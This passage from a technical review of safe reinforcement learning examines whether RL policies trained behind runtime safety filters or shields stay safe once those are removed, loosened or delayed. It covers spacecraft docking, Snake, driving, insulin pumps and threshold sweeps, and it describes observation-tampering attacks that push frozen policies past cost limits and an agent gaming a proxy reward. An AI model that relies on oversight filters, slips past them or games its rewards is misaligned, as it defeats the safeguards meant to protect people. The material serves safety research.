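| No filter, no penalty | 0.73 | 0.27 | 144 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 0.92 | 0.34 | 148 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 |
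| Filter, corrected actions recorded | 0.02 | 0.00 | 90 |

The agents trained behind the filter without a penalty relied on it to stay within the limits. With the filter on, episodes averaged 483 steps, and the filter intervened on 137 of those steps. With it off, episodes averaged 176 steps, and the craft was breaking a limit during 148 of those steps.

The agents that trained without a filter did just as badly without it as the dependent agents, so training with a filter is not necessary for this failure. Neither group was penalised for speeding. The craft is rewarded for each metre it closes, and with a discount factor of about 0.989, it gets a higher return by closing the distance sooner. Agents that lost reward for speeding learned to obey the limit and docked equally well with and without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues write that agents can become dependent only if they train with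 a filter. That may be true of how they use the word, but agents that first encountered the filter in the test showed the same gap between performance with and without it.

The penalty for interventions helped less here, perhaps partly because it was small. Each intervention reduced the reward by 0.001, so the 108 interventions in an average episode reduced it by about 0.11, while a successful docking added 1. For the penalised agents without a filter, a single step of speeding subtracted at least 0.1. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

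In three-dimensional docking with the same type of filter, the penalty worked. Penalised agents succeeded in 0.89 of episodes with the filter on and 0.92 with it off. The filter intervened on only one step in 1,000 episodes, so switching it off could hardly change anything. Agents without the penalty still depended on the filter for safety. They averaged 152 violations per episode with it off, even though their success rate fell only from 0.50 to 0.44.

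For the pendulum, PPO agents with and without the penalty scored about 988 out of 1,000 whether the filter was on or off. The filter never intervened in these tests. The pendulum's reward is highest when it stands upright and still, which is also its safest state, so a policy gains nothing by going near the limit.

Even on the pendulum, some agents failed with the filter off. PPO agents trained on corrected actions scored 851 with the filter and 307 without it, lasting an average of only 65 of the 200 steps without it. SAC agents trained behind the filter without a penalty averaged 199.8 steps with it off. The mean and standard deviation are consistent with a single failure, seven steps into one of the 1,000 episodes. A test of 100 episodes would probably have missed that failure.

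### "Sometimes"

Hamilton and colleagues found that agents trained with a filter sometimes become dependent on it, which they attribute to chance. They write that training with a filter always carries this risk, and that the random seed determines whether a given agent becomes dependent. They say that with other seeds, different agents would probably have become dependent.

It is plausible that only some agents were affected, since reinforcement learning often gives very different results from one seed to the next, but their tables don't establish this. They cite the larger standard deviations in the dependent set-ups as evidence. But when each outcome is either success or failure, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which depends only on the success rate *p*. With *p* = 0.341 this gives 0.474, exactly the figure in their table. Ten agents that each succeed a third of the time would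 give roughly this figure, and so would three or four agents that always succeed and six or seven that always fail. In the caption to their training curves, they also write that all the agents trained with a filter in this task learned to depend on it. Success rates for each seed would show whether only some did.

The tables contain a rough check on how noisy the averages are. Agents trained without a filter or a penalty appear four times in two-dimensional docking, once beside each type of filter. The type of filter can't have affected them with the filter off, so these are in effect four repeats of one experiment, and their success rates are 0.47, 0.37, 0.27 and 0.20. A difference of 0.1 in this task therefore means little. The improvement from 0.34 to 0.46 that came with the intervention penalty may be noise, but the difference between 148 violations and one is far too large to be noise.

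Whether agents came to depend on the filter also varied with the type of filter. Among penalised PPO agents in two-dimensional docking, those trained with the explicit simplex filter showed no dependence. Their success rate was 0.88 with the filter on and 0.89 with it off, with about one violation per episode. Turning the filter off reduced success from 0.93 to 0.80 for agents trained with the explicit ASIF and from 0.95 to 0.77 for those trained with the implicit ASIF, and both groups had more than 150 violations per episode. Hamilton and colleagues recommend the explicit simplex filter for training. They suggest that it leaves the agent more room to explore because it intervenes only at the last moment, while an ASIF keeps steering the agent away from the boundary.

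A policy can depend on a filter for safety and still succeed almost as often without it. Agents trained behind the explicit simplex filter without a penalty docked in 85% of episodes with the filter on and 83% with it off, but with it off they broke a limit on about two thirds of their steps. They were not entirely safe with the filter on either. Their average return was then −22.5, and only the speeding penalty in the task's reward table is large enough to explain that. The filter apparently allowed speeds that the reward counted as violations. If so, comparing results with the filter on and off understates how unsafe the policy is on its own.

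SAC is hard to compare with PPO for a different reason. Hamilton and colleagues report that dependence on the filter was less common with SAC. But in two-dimensional docking, with a reward tuned for PPO, the SAC agents succeeded in fewer than 6% of episodes even with the filter on, so their success rate could hardly fall when it was turned off. They still became less safe without it. For agents trained with the implicit simplex filter and no penalty, the average return fell from 0.5 with the filter on to −49 with it off, and the craft broke a limit on 357 of 576 steps.

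Counting a filter's interventions can't always replace a test with the filter off. If the filter never changes an action, switching it off can't change those runs, but frequent interventions don't prove that the policy needs the filter. In two-dimensional docking, the explicit ASIF intervened on 135 steps per episode for agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for violations. Without it, those agents committed only about one violation and succeeded just as often. In three-dimensional docking, the implicit ASIF intervened on every step of such agents' episodes. They succeeded only 3% of the time with it on and 80% with it off.

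### Snakes and pedestrians

In the docking task, training without the filter produced safer agents only when the reward also penalised speeding. In two other experiments, the reward heavily penalised collisions from the start, and the agents trained without the filter were safer.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) uses a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off its opponent. Before the snake reaches a crossing, the shield calculates each corridor's risk of a collision in the next few steps and blocks the corridors where the risk is too high. If all of them are too risky, it leaves the safest one open.

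A shield like this prevents the agent from learning from bad experiences. An unshielded snake that turns into a dangerous corridor may crash and lose 100 points, which lowers its estimate of that move. A shielded snake never makes the move, so its estimate never drops, and the move may look just as good as a safe one when the shield is gone. Könighofer and colleagues therefore also tried "informed" shields, which subtract 100 points for every action they block, so the agent is penalized without having to crash.

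They trained agents for 270,000 steps and paused every 10,000 steps to play 1,000 games without the shield. During training, all the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one. In the games without a shield, the order was reversed. The final results for a reckless snake, whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent, were as follows:

| Training | Wins in 1,000 games, shield on | Wins in 1,000 games, shield off |
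|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Shield | 906 | 698 |
| Informed shield, blocks risks above 1% | 919 | 776 |
| Informed shield, blocks risks above 50% | 925 | 741 |

With the shield on, the four policies were almost indistinguishable. None of them lost to a collision, and they failed to win only when the opponent finished its apples first. With the shield off, the snake trained without one won 43 fewer games, and the snake trained behind an ordinary shield won 208 fewer. Snakes trained behind the informed shields did better than the one trained behind the ordinary shield, but much worse than the one trained without a shield. Results were similar for a more cautious snake, trained mainly to collect apples. Training behind the strict informed shield clearly reduced its collisions, while training behind the permissive one left it about as unsafe as training behind an ordinary shield.

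The penalty of 100 points per blocked action didn't work. It was as large as the penalty for losing a game, so it can't have been too small, as the docking penalty may have been. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that it came at the wrong point. The informed shield penalises a turn that could lead to a crash several moves later, while an unshielded snake loses its points at the crash itself, so the agent may find it harder to connect the early penalty with the danger. The researchers didn't test this possibility. The table also seems to describe one trained policy for each method, so luck in training may account for part of the differences between the informed shields.

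A driving experiment found a larger effect. Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020), in *ShieldNN*, built a filter that corrects a simulated car's steering so that it stays at least four metres from an obstacle. The obstacles were pedestrians standing at random places on a curved road. Hitting one ended the episode and cost 100 points. The researchers trained three agents with PPO and then ran each of them for 200 episodes with the filter and 200 without. They also repeated the test with the pedestrians moved by random amounts, typically a metre or two. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the car hit someone:

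| Training | Filter on | Filter off | Filter off, pedestrians moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pedestrians, no filter | 0.5 | 99.5 | 79.5 |
| Pedestrians, no filter | 0 | 8.5 | 34 |
| Pedestrians and filter | 0 | 44 | 60 |

With the filter on, all three agents seemed able to drive. With it off, the agent that had never encountered a pedestrian hit one almost every time. The agent trained with the filter performed between the other two. It had experienced only three collisions during training, so it learned almost nothing from the 100-point collision penalty. But its reward also included a term for keeping away from obstacles, which may explain how it avoided pedestrians more than half the time.

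With 200 test episodes each, the difference between 8.5% and 44% is too large to be chance in testing. It could still be partly chance in training, because Ferlez and colleagues trained only one agent for each condition. The agent that trained with the filter also collected 28% more reward than the one that faced pedestrians without it, because fewer of its episodes ended early.

These results are more consistent with the docking experiment than they first appear. The unfiltered snake and the unfiltered car lost 100 points when they collided, so they could learn from a penalty that their filtered counterparts rarely received. The unfiltered spacecraft lost no points for speeding unless the designers added a penalty, so without one, there was no penalty for the filter to prevent. In all three experiments, the policies that stayed safest without the filter were the ones that had lost points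 for their own violations during training.

### When "removing the filter" means something else

Papers on runtime filters often include an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect. If the researchers remove the filter during training, the experiment tests how the filter affects learning and may not show whether the finished policy needs it.

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that choose both a control command and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals require less communication. A filter predicts the next state and substitutes a conventional controller if, for example, a pendulum is about to tilt too far. The researchers disabled the filter and its penalty, and compared the best policies from three seeds with the full method's. Without them, the average interval between updates fell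 from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart balancing a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a plane. The quadrotor's sideways deviations roughly tripled.

As described, this experiment compares separately trained policies. It suggests that training behind a filter produced better policies, because they could try long intervals without falling over. But a policy that owes its skill to a filter may no longer need it, or may still fall over when the filter is removed.

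Haroon and colleagues partly answer this question by reporting how often the filter intervened. On a more complicated three-dimensional quadrotor, it never intervened in their tests, even when the craft was 30% heavier or lighter than in training, so switching it off would have made no difference in those runs. On a cart and pole 30% lighter than in training, the filter intervened on about 14% of steps. A policy that rarely needs its filter under normal conditions may therefore depend on it when the machine changes, and a test under normal conditions would not reveal this.

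### Insulin pumps

The test would be especially useful for an artificial pancreas, which reads a diabetic patient's glucose and sets the insulin dose. Too much insulin can cause a coma or death within hours. Researchers who use reinforcement learning for this often put a separate safety module between the policy and the pump, and a doctor would want to know how much of the safety comes from the policy and how much from the module.

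Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, trained a PPO policy for each of 30 simulated patients. Their safety module multiplies the policy's dose by a coefficient. If *g* is the latest glucose reading and *g*′ the one before it, both in milligrams per decilitre, the coefficient is

$$\frac{g}{112.517}\left(\frac{g}{g'}\right)^2,$$

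where 112.517 is the ideal reading. The module also reduces doses at night and stops insulin altogether when the reading is below 80. Over ten simulated days per patient, the median patient spent 87.45% of the time in the healthy range of 70 to 180, and no patient had a severe low.

Those results come from the policy and the module together. Zhao and colleagues ran ablations on one simulated patient, but they varied ten techniques for training the policy, and their results and discussion include no run with the module off. They nevertheless conclude that the trained model captures the patient's glucose dynamics "without solely relying on the safety module". Their evidence is one day of a simulated adolescent's treatment with the module on. The module would have produced some of that day's behavior with any policy, such as stopping insulin in the evening when the glucose reading was very low.

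Switching this module off would also be an unusually drastic change, because it increases some doses as well as blocking dangerous ones. If the glucose reading rises from 170 to 180, the coefficient is about 1.8, so the module nearly doubles the dose. Without it, a patient might spend more time with high glucose as well as with low glucose. To test whether the policy depends on the emergency stop, Zhao and colleagues would have to remove only the stop below 80 and keep the rest of the module.

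*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar difficulty. A learned model predicts how glucose will respond to each candidate dose, and the system rejects doses that would bring it below 54. If every candidate fails, a separate safety controller takes over. The same predictions also supply good doses for the policy to learn from, so retraining without the predictive model would remove those training examples as well as the limiter. To isolate the limiter's effect, a test would have to freeze the trained policy and switch off the rejection of doses.

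### Is the policy unsafe, or only lost?

Removing a filter takes a policy into unfamiliar states. The car, for example, had hardly ever come close to a pedestrian while it trained behind its filter. One can therefore object that the test is unfair, because nearly any policy would fail it and it reveals little about what the policy has learned.

This objection can be ignored when deciding whether the policy may run without its filter, because a car that hits pedestrians is unsafe even if it does so because it is lost. The objection matters more when choosing a remedy, since practice would help a policy that is lost but not one like the full-throttle van.

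The docking experiment provides some evidence that, for these spacecraft, the lack of a penalty explains more than the lack of practice. With the filter on, the dependent agents in the table above triggered an intervention on 28% of their steps. They had visited similar states throughout training, so unfamiliarity can't explain the unsafe actions they proposed there. The agents trained without a filter had plenty of experience of flying too fast, but they did no better without one than the dependent agents did.

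The snakes are a less clear case because a shielded snake may lack two kinds of experience. It may have passed a crossing hundreds of times without ever entering the corridor that the shield blocks, so it has never tried that action at a familiar crossing. Könighofer and colleagues describe this gap. Once the snake enters the corridor, it may also be in an unfamiliar position, with the opponent's body closing off the exit. Their results don't separate the untried action from the unfamiliar position.

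The objection is a serious one for the driving experiment. The agent that trained with pedestrians and no filter hit one in 8.5% of episodes, and in 34% after the researchers moved the pedestrians slightly. No filter was added or removed between the two tests, so the unfamiliar positions alone raised its collision rate by about 25 percentage points. Part of the 44% collision rate for the agent that trained behind the filter could have the same cause. Ferlez and colleagues could have learned more by recording the steering commands that the filter corrected, or by switching the filter off for a second at a time, so that the agent would act alone while still in a familiar situation.

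Even a fair test of this kind would not show how a policy behaves when its limit changes slightly. Suppose two snakes play behind a shield that blocks every move with more than a 1% risk of a crash, and their other moves carry no risk. Without the shield, the first snake would make one move with a 40% risk in about one game in ten, and the second would make two moves with a 2% risk in every game. Both would crash in about 4% of games, so their test results would be the same. If someone raises the shield's threshold from 1% to 5%, the first snake still never crashes, because the shield still blocks its risky move, but the second crashes as often as it would with no shield.

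## Experiments that loosen the limit a little

The two snakes at the end of the last section crash equally often without a shield, but only one of them crashes more when the shield's threshold rises from 1% to 5%. Changing the limit in small steps is one way to tell such policies apart.

Researchers have made several kinds of small change, and the meaning of their results depends on what they kept fixed. Some trained a new policy at every threshold. Others trained one policy that takes the threshold as an input, then froze the policy and varied the threshold. Liu and colleagues, whose lemmas on tempting policies came up earlier, kept both the policy and the threshold fixed and changed what the policy observed.

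### Retraining at each threshold

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit how often a bad episode may happen, where a CMDP limits the average cost. If *C* is the total cost of an episode and ℓ is a cost limit, they require

$$\Pr(C>\ell)\le\varepsilon.$$

An engineer could loosen either ℓ or ε, and their experiment varied ε.

A small ε is hard to enforce directly because violations rarely turn up in practice episodes. Tangri and Calliess therefore use a stricter condition that needs only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the episode cost. Cantelli's inequality says that a random quantity exceeds its mean by *x* or more with a probability of at most σ²/(σ² + *x*²), whatever its distribution. Setting *x* = ℓ − μ and requiring this bound to be at most ε gives

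$$\frac{\ell-\mu}{\sigma}\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

The mean cost has to be seven standard deviations below the limit when ε = 0.02 and three when ε = 0.1. This condition guarantees that a policy meets the original constraint, but it also excludes many policies that meet that constraint.

The sweep used a small grid world, a frozen lake where each visit to an icy tile costs 1. The cost limit was 15, and results were averaged over 500 random seeds. At each ε, the violation rate settled at a quarter to a half of the threshold. If that holds in general, doubling ε leaves the actual rate no higher than the old ε. These policies used less than their whole budget because training held them to the stricter condition, whereas in theory an optimal policy uses all of it.

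The size of the reserve depends on both the method and the task. In a separate comparison with the threshold ε fixed at 0.02, the violation rate settled at 0.002 for a four-legged robot with a limited battery, at 0.011 for a robot that had to avoid hazards, and at 0.016 on the frozen lake with a cost limit of 5.5. The reserve ranged from nine tenths of the threshold down to a fifth of it. An older method, which Tangri and Calliess set up to count violations directly, settled above the threshold on all three tasks, at 0.030, 0.060 and 0.041. It also earned more reward on all three tasks; on the battery task, for example, it earned 203, compared with 81.

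Averages like these describe what a training method tends to produce at a given threshold. They don't show how any one finished policy would respond to a looser limit, because each point on the curve comes from different policies. They also don't show how far a single policy may be from the average. On the frozen lake, the average of 0.016 has a standard error of 0.007 over 30 seeds, which implies a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.04. Four seeds had violation rates above the threshold although the average was below it, and an engineer might deploy a policy from one of those four.

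The comparison also shows that estimates based on the mean and spread of the costs can greatly overstate how much room there is to loosen a limit. The mean cost was typically 6.1 standard deviations below the limit on the first robot task and 5.0 on the second. If the costs followed a normal distribution, the robots would exceed the limit in roughly one episode in a billion on the first task and one in ten million on the second. They exceeded it in about one in 500 and one in 90.

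Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, retrained agents behind different shields. The agent had to reach a goal near lava, crossing slippery tiles where it had a 10% chance of slipping sideways. As in the Snake experiment, the shield blocked every action whose risk exceeded a threshold, δ. An action's risk is the probability that the agent ends up in an unsafe state if it takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. They trained agents at δ = 0.01, at δ = 0.001 and without a shield, five times each.

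They describe both shields as effective. The shielded agents soon earned high rewards and fell into the lava only a few times, while the unshielded agents eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. Loosening the shield tenfold seems to have done little harm. But the shield was on in both cases, and a new agent had adapted to each setting, so the result is mainly evidence about the shields.

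It also may not carry over to other tasks, because δ applies to each action separately. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions in an episode, each with a 1% chance of an immediate fall and no danger afterwards. A shield with δ = 0.01 allows all of them, and the agent falls in 39% of episodes. If δ is 0.001 and each of the 50 actions has a 0.1% chance of a fall, the agent falls in 5% of episodes. The difference would hardly affect an agent that seldom takes actions near the limit. So the harm a looser shield allows depends on how often the policy takes such actions, and that can change with retraining.

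### Policies that take the threshold as an input

When a policy takes the threshold as an input, an operator who raises the threshold from 10 to 20 is allowing more cost, so a rise in cost is not in itself a failure. The policy fails if its cost exceeds the new threshold.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a policy from recorded runs alone. A transformer is a neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence. This one predicts the next action from recent states and actions, the reward still wanted, and the cost still allowed. After each step, the program reduces these last two numbers by the reward and cost just received. A robot that starts with a cost allowance of 10 and commits one violation has 9 left.

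They tested it on two kinds of task, which also appear in most of the experiments below. In the Run tasks, a simulated robot earns reward for running fast between two boundaries, and it incurs a cost if it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for running in a circle, but the circle extends beyond the safe region, and leaving that region incurs a cost.

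When the requested cost was within the range of the recorded runs, the actual cost followed it and stayed below it. When the requested cost exceeded the highest recorded cost, the actual cost levelled off. A simpler network, trained to imitate the recordings with the requested cost as an extra input, also adapted to some extent within the range. Beyond that range, its cost rose steeply in the task with a running car, and its reward fell sharply in the other tasks.

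Levelling off is the safer of these outcomes, but an operator can't rely on it. The recordings contain no examples at those thresholds, so a policy's behaviour there depends on how its network happens to extrapolate.

Policies also had to be trained with some care to stay within a threshold inside the recorded range. With a threshold of 10, the constrained decision transformer's average cost was between 45% and 88% of the threshold on five tasks. An ordinary decision transformer with a cost allowance added to its input averaged nearly 12 times the threshold in the task with the running car, so the allowance evidently had little effect on its behavior.

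An operator may also request more reward than any recorded run achieved at the requested cost. The constrained decision transformer trains on extra examples that pair such a request with the best recorded run within the cost limit, so it learns to give up reward first when it can't meet both targets. When the researchers left out these examples and requested more and more reward, the cost exceeded the limit, even though they hadn't changed the limit. In a policy of this kind, requesting more reward can have the same effect as loosening the limit.

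The constrained decision transformer did worse in tests by another team. In *GAS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the threshold from 10% to 90% of the maximum cost, in steps of 10 percentage points. Their method, also called GAS, estimates how much reward and cost are achievable from the current state under the operator's request, then chooses an action to match. Its cost stayed below the threshold throughout, while the constrained decision transformer's cost sometimes exceeded it, especially at thresholds under 30%.

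Averaged over thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, the constrained decision transformer exceeded its limit in eight of twelve tasks, by 1% to 126%. GAS exceeded it in none, although in one task it reached 99% of the limit. At thresholds of 70% to 90%, both methods stayed within the limit on average in all eight Run and Circle tasks of the older benchmark. In those tasks, loosening the thresholds raised GAS's average reward, as a share of the best in the recordings, from 0.66 to 0.86, but raised the constrained decision transformer's only from 0.67 to 0.80.

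So in these tests, tight thresholds were harder to obey than loose ones. The developers of GAS say it succeeded because it can combine safe stretches from different recordings. An overshoot of 3 units is also 30% of a threshold of 10 but only 4% of a threshold of 70, which may explain part of the difference.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy that learns from practice. It practised at thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, and they tested it at thirteen thresholds from 10 to 70. The method splits its estimates of future reward and cost into two parts:

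$$Q(s,a\mid d)=\psi(s,a)^{\top}z(d).$$

The features ψ describe the situation and the action, and the weights *z* depend only on the threshold *d*. If each weight is approximately a polynomial in *d*, a few practice thresholds are enough to estimate the weights for the thresholds between them. Yao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the cost can exceed such a threshold, which shrinks with more practice thresholds. The bound applies only within the interval over which the practice thresholds are evenly spaced.

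They measured the excess cost, meaning the amount by which the cost exceeded the threshold, or zero if it didn't. Averaged over all thirteen thresholds, the excess ranged from 0.2 to 3.1 across five tasks. Two standard algorithms with the threshold added to their input had average excesses between 2.8 and 23.7.

Another comparison method shows that a policy can behave badly between two settings that are nearly safe. Yao and colleagues trained separate policies for thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, and blended the two nearest ones to cover the rest. For a threshold of 50, the blend was half the policy for 40 and half the policy for 60. With one learning algorithm and a running drone, the excess averaged 48 over all thirteen thresholds but 60 over the ten that had no policy of their own, which implies an average of only about 7 at the three trained thresholds. Testing the drone only at 20, 40 and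 60 would therefore have missed most of the excess.

Blending two policies at every step creates a new policy, whose cost needn't lie between those of the original two, as with the van at the two junctions. Even so, the same blending method did better than Yao and colleagues' own method with a running four-legged robot, where its average excess was 0.2 compared with 3.1.

### Pushing a frozen policy towards more reward

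Liu and colleagues attack a frozen policy without loosening any limit. Their attacks show how close the policy's behaviour is to the more rewarding behaviour that a looser limit would permit.

Suppose the steady van has no governor, and someone tampers with its speedometer so that it reads 4 km/h too low. The policy speeds up until the speedometer shows 80, so the van travels at 84. Its deliveries arrive earlier, and a dispatcher who watches only delivery times sees an improvement.

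Liu and colleagues looked for the most effective tampering of this kind. At each step, the attacker knows the true state *s* and may show the policy any observation $\tilde s$ from a small set *B(s)* around it. The maximum-reward attack chooses

$$\nu(s)=\arg\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big],$$

where *Q*ᵣ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward expected after taking action *a* in the true state and then following the policy undisturbed. In other words, the attacker picks the false observation that leads the policy to the most rewarding action. The maximum-cost attack does the same with expected cost.

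An attack can make a policy unsafe by helping it earn more reward. If the attack raises the reward of the best permitted policy, it turns that policy into a tempting one, so it must also push the cost over the threshold. A monitor that watches only for a fall in reward would miss this attack.

They attacked policies that had almost no violations under normal conditions. The attacker could change each part of the observation by up to 0.05 for the cars, and by up to 0.025 for the drones and the four-legged "ants". Each figure is an average over five training runs, with 50 episodes for each:

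| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, maximum-reward attack | Cost, no attack | Cost, maximum-reward attack | Cost under the attack after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 359 | 0 | 79 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 | 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 | 2.4 |
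| Ant-Circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 | 3.0 |

The cost rose in all six tasks, while the reward rose in four. The reward fell by a third in Car-Circle and by 83% in Drone-Circle, so a reward monitor would have detected those attacks. This may be because the formula uses *Q*ᵣ, which is calculated as if the policy will act undisturbed after the current step, but the attacker disturbs it again at the next one. The trained policies are also not exactly optimal, so the lemma on tempting policies doesn't strictly apply to them.

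The direction of the disturbance mattered more than its size. An attack that tries to change the policy's actions as much as possible lowered the reward but barely raised the cost, probably because the robots slowed down and stayed away from danger. Even after Liu and colleagues improved this attack by using it only in risky situations, it raised the cost in Car-Run to only 3.7. The maximum-reward attack, with the same allowance of 0.05, raised it to 184. In Ant-Run and Car-Circle, the maximum-reward attack even raised the cost about twice as much as the attack that aimed directly to raise it.

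In Car-Run, the cost rose from 0.2 to 184, but the reward, which comes from speed, rose by only 11%. The cost seems to count the steps on which the car breaks a rule, so the car probably drove somewhat too fast for almost the whole episode. This clearly violates the constraint, but the figures don't show how much harm it would do, and on an empty track it might do none.

Adversarial training, which trains the policy under attack, greatly reduced the damage. Policies trained against the maximum-reward attack kept their average cost under it below 7 in every task, but lost between 11% and 49% of their reward under normal conditions. Training with random errors in the observations did not protect policies as well. In Car-Run, the attack still raised the cost of a policy trained that way to 184.

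These are worst-case results. The attacker needs to know the true state, the policy and its estimates of future reward, and ordinary sensor errors aren't chosen to increase reward. But an optimiser that retrains the policy under a looser threshold also searches for more reward, and the attacks suggest that it wouldn't have to search far to find it.

### Gradual rises and sudden jumps

Cost rose fairly gradually with the threshold in the better threshold-conditioned policies. However, none of these experiments measured harm separately from the constrained cost, so they would have missed a case like the three-action controller, where raising the threshold by 10% made the harm almost six times as large.

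An older study measured the two sides separately, using rewards instead of costs. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on a proxy reward, which only approximates what the designer wants, and also recorded the true reward. They varied the agents' capability through network size, training time, noise in the observations and how finely the agents could adjust their actions. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability, and the true reward dropped sharply.

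In one simulation, a policy controls a car that is about to join a motorway. The proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars, while the designer wants short journeys. Policies with small networks merged into the traffic, but those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so the other cars didn't have to slow down. This raised both the average speed and the average journey time, because the stopped car never completed its journey.

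This is only indirect evidence about looser limits, because Pan and colleagues trained a new agent at each level of capability, and because finer control over actions is different from a wider range of actions. Still, their result shows that a small change in what an agent can do may lead training to a completely different strategy, as happened with the deterministic version of the three-action controller when its threshold reached 2.

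A frozen policy can't discover a new strategy in this way, but its harm can still jump if a small change in its input produces a very different action. Liu and colleagues derive a limit on such jumps. Let *L* be the most that the policy's action probabilities can change per unit of change in the observation, and let *b* be the size of the disturbance. If the attacker disturbs a single observation in state *s*, the expected cost from there rises by at most

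$$2Lb\left(p_s C_m+\frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where *C*ₘ is the highest possible cost of one step and *p*ₛ is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state on the next step. With *L* = 1, *b* = 0.05, *C*ₘ = 1, γ = 0.99 and no immediate danger, the bound is 9.9. Halving the disturbance halves the bound. A policy that reacts gently to its observations therefore can't become much more dangerous after a tiny disturbance, while one with a very large *L* can.

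Neither this bound nor the experiments cover the case of the two snakes, where someone loosens a runtime filter in small steps while the policy stays frozen. Pranger and Könighofer retrained their agents behind each shield, and the frozen-policy experiments in the previous section switched the filter off completely.

With a shield like Pranger and Könighofer's, one could do the experiment by running the same frozen policy behind dozens of thresholds without recalculating the risks. Their software calculates the risk of every action in every state once, and the user sets the threshold δ afterwards.

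In a world with finitely many states and actions, the harm would rise in steps as δ increases, because the table contains only finitely many different risks and the set of permitted actions changes only when δ reaches one of them. To simplify the lava task, suppose an agent falls in only if it slips once for each tile between it and the lava, with a 10% chance each time. The risks at distances of three, two and one are then 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Raising δ from 0.01 to 0.09 permits nothing new, but at 0.1 the agent may walk along the edge. An evaluator who tried only 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the policy would stay safe under any looser shield. Choosing the test thresholds from the table of risks would avoid that mistake.

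## Limits that act late

A limit can fail even when its setting is unchanged, because it acts later than its designers expected. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. A runtime filter leaves the car's policy in control until the wall is 25 metres away, then applies the brakes. If the filter acts at once, the car stops just as it reaches the wall. If it acts 0.2 seconds late, the car travels 4 metres before it starts braking. That leaves 21 metres, so the car hits the wall at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 21) = 8 m/s.

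A second car has a policy that slows down for walls. When it is 25 metres from the wall, it has slowed to 10 m/s and is still braking. It needs only 6.25 metres to stop, so the same delay does not make it crash. If the filter always acts on time, neither car hits the wall, and their safety records are the same.

For the first car, any delay is harmful. If a filter that waits until the last moment acts τ seconds late, a car with speed *v* and braking *a* hits the wall at √(2*av*τ). Even a delay of a hundredth of a second gives an impact speed of 1.8 m/s. The impact speed also depends on what the policy does during the delay. The formula assumes that the car holds its speed, but if the policy accelerates at 3 m/s² until the brakes act, the car hits the wall at about 9.5 m/s.

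A filter that allowed for the delay would brake at 29 metres and stop the car in time. It would need the length of the delay and a prediction of what the car will do during it.

### Where the delay comes from

A filter may work from slightly outdated data because sensors and networks take time. Computing a response adds to the delay, as does getting that response to the wheels. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (Molnar, Kiss and colleagues, 2021) gives typical delays of milliseconds for robots, a few tenths of a second for automated vehicles, and days for models of epidemics. For the powertrain of a passenger car, it gives 0.5 to 1 second.

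Computation also causes a less obvious delay. A digital controller recalculates its command at fixed intervals and holds it in between, so at 20 updates per second a command can be up to 50 milliseconds out of date. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) describes a simulation of a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled machine, with a filter meant to keep it within half a metre of a fixed point. The filter succeeded at 40 updates per second but failed at 20, and it also failed when its commands took 30 milliseconds to have an effect. Another version, with a margin for the errors these delays cause, kept the Segway within the half-metre limit.

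A delay can distinguish a policy that needs the filter from one that just finds the task harder only if the delay affects the filter alone. If only the filter's own sensors or computation are slow, the policy's commands get through as before, and the second car brakes normally. If the brakes are slow, even a careful policy may brake too late. The same is true if the policy and filter share a slow sensor, or if the filter holds back every command until it has checked it.

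Human review is far slower than any of these, and its effect depends on what happens while the reviewer decides. If a dispatcher has to approve each route before a van leaves, a ten-minute wait delays the parcels but lets no bad route through, though the approval can be out of date if a road floods in the meantime. If the van leaves at once and the dispatcher can only recall it, a van that drives recklessly will do so for ten minutes before the recall. The harm then depends on how long the review takes and how much damage the policy can do per minute.

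### Slowing down before the boundary

Many filters for moving machines use a control barrier function. The designer picks a function *h* of the machine's state that is positive where the machine is safe and zero at the boundary. For a van approaching a wall, *h* could be the remaining distance. The filter then allows only commands for which

$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\gamma h,$$

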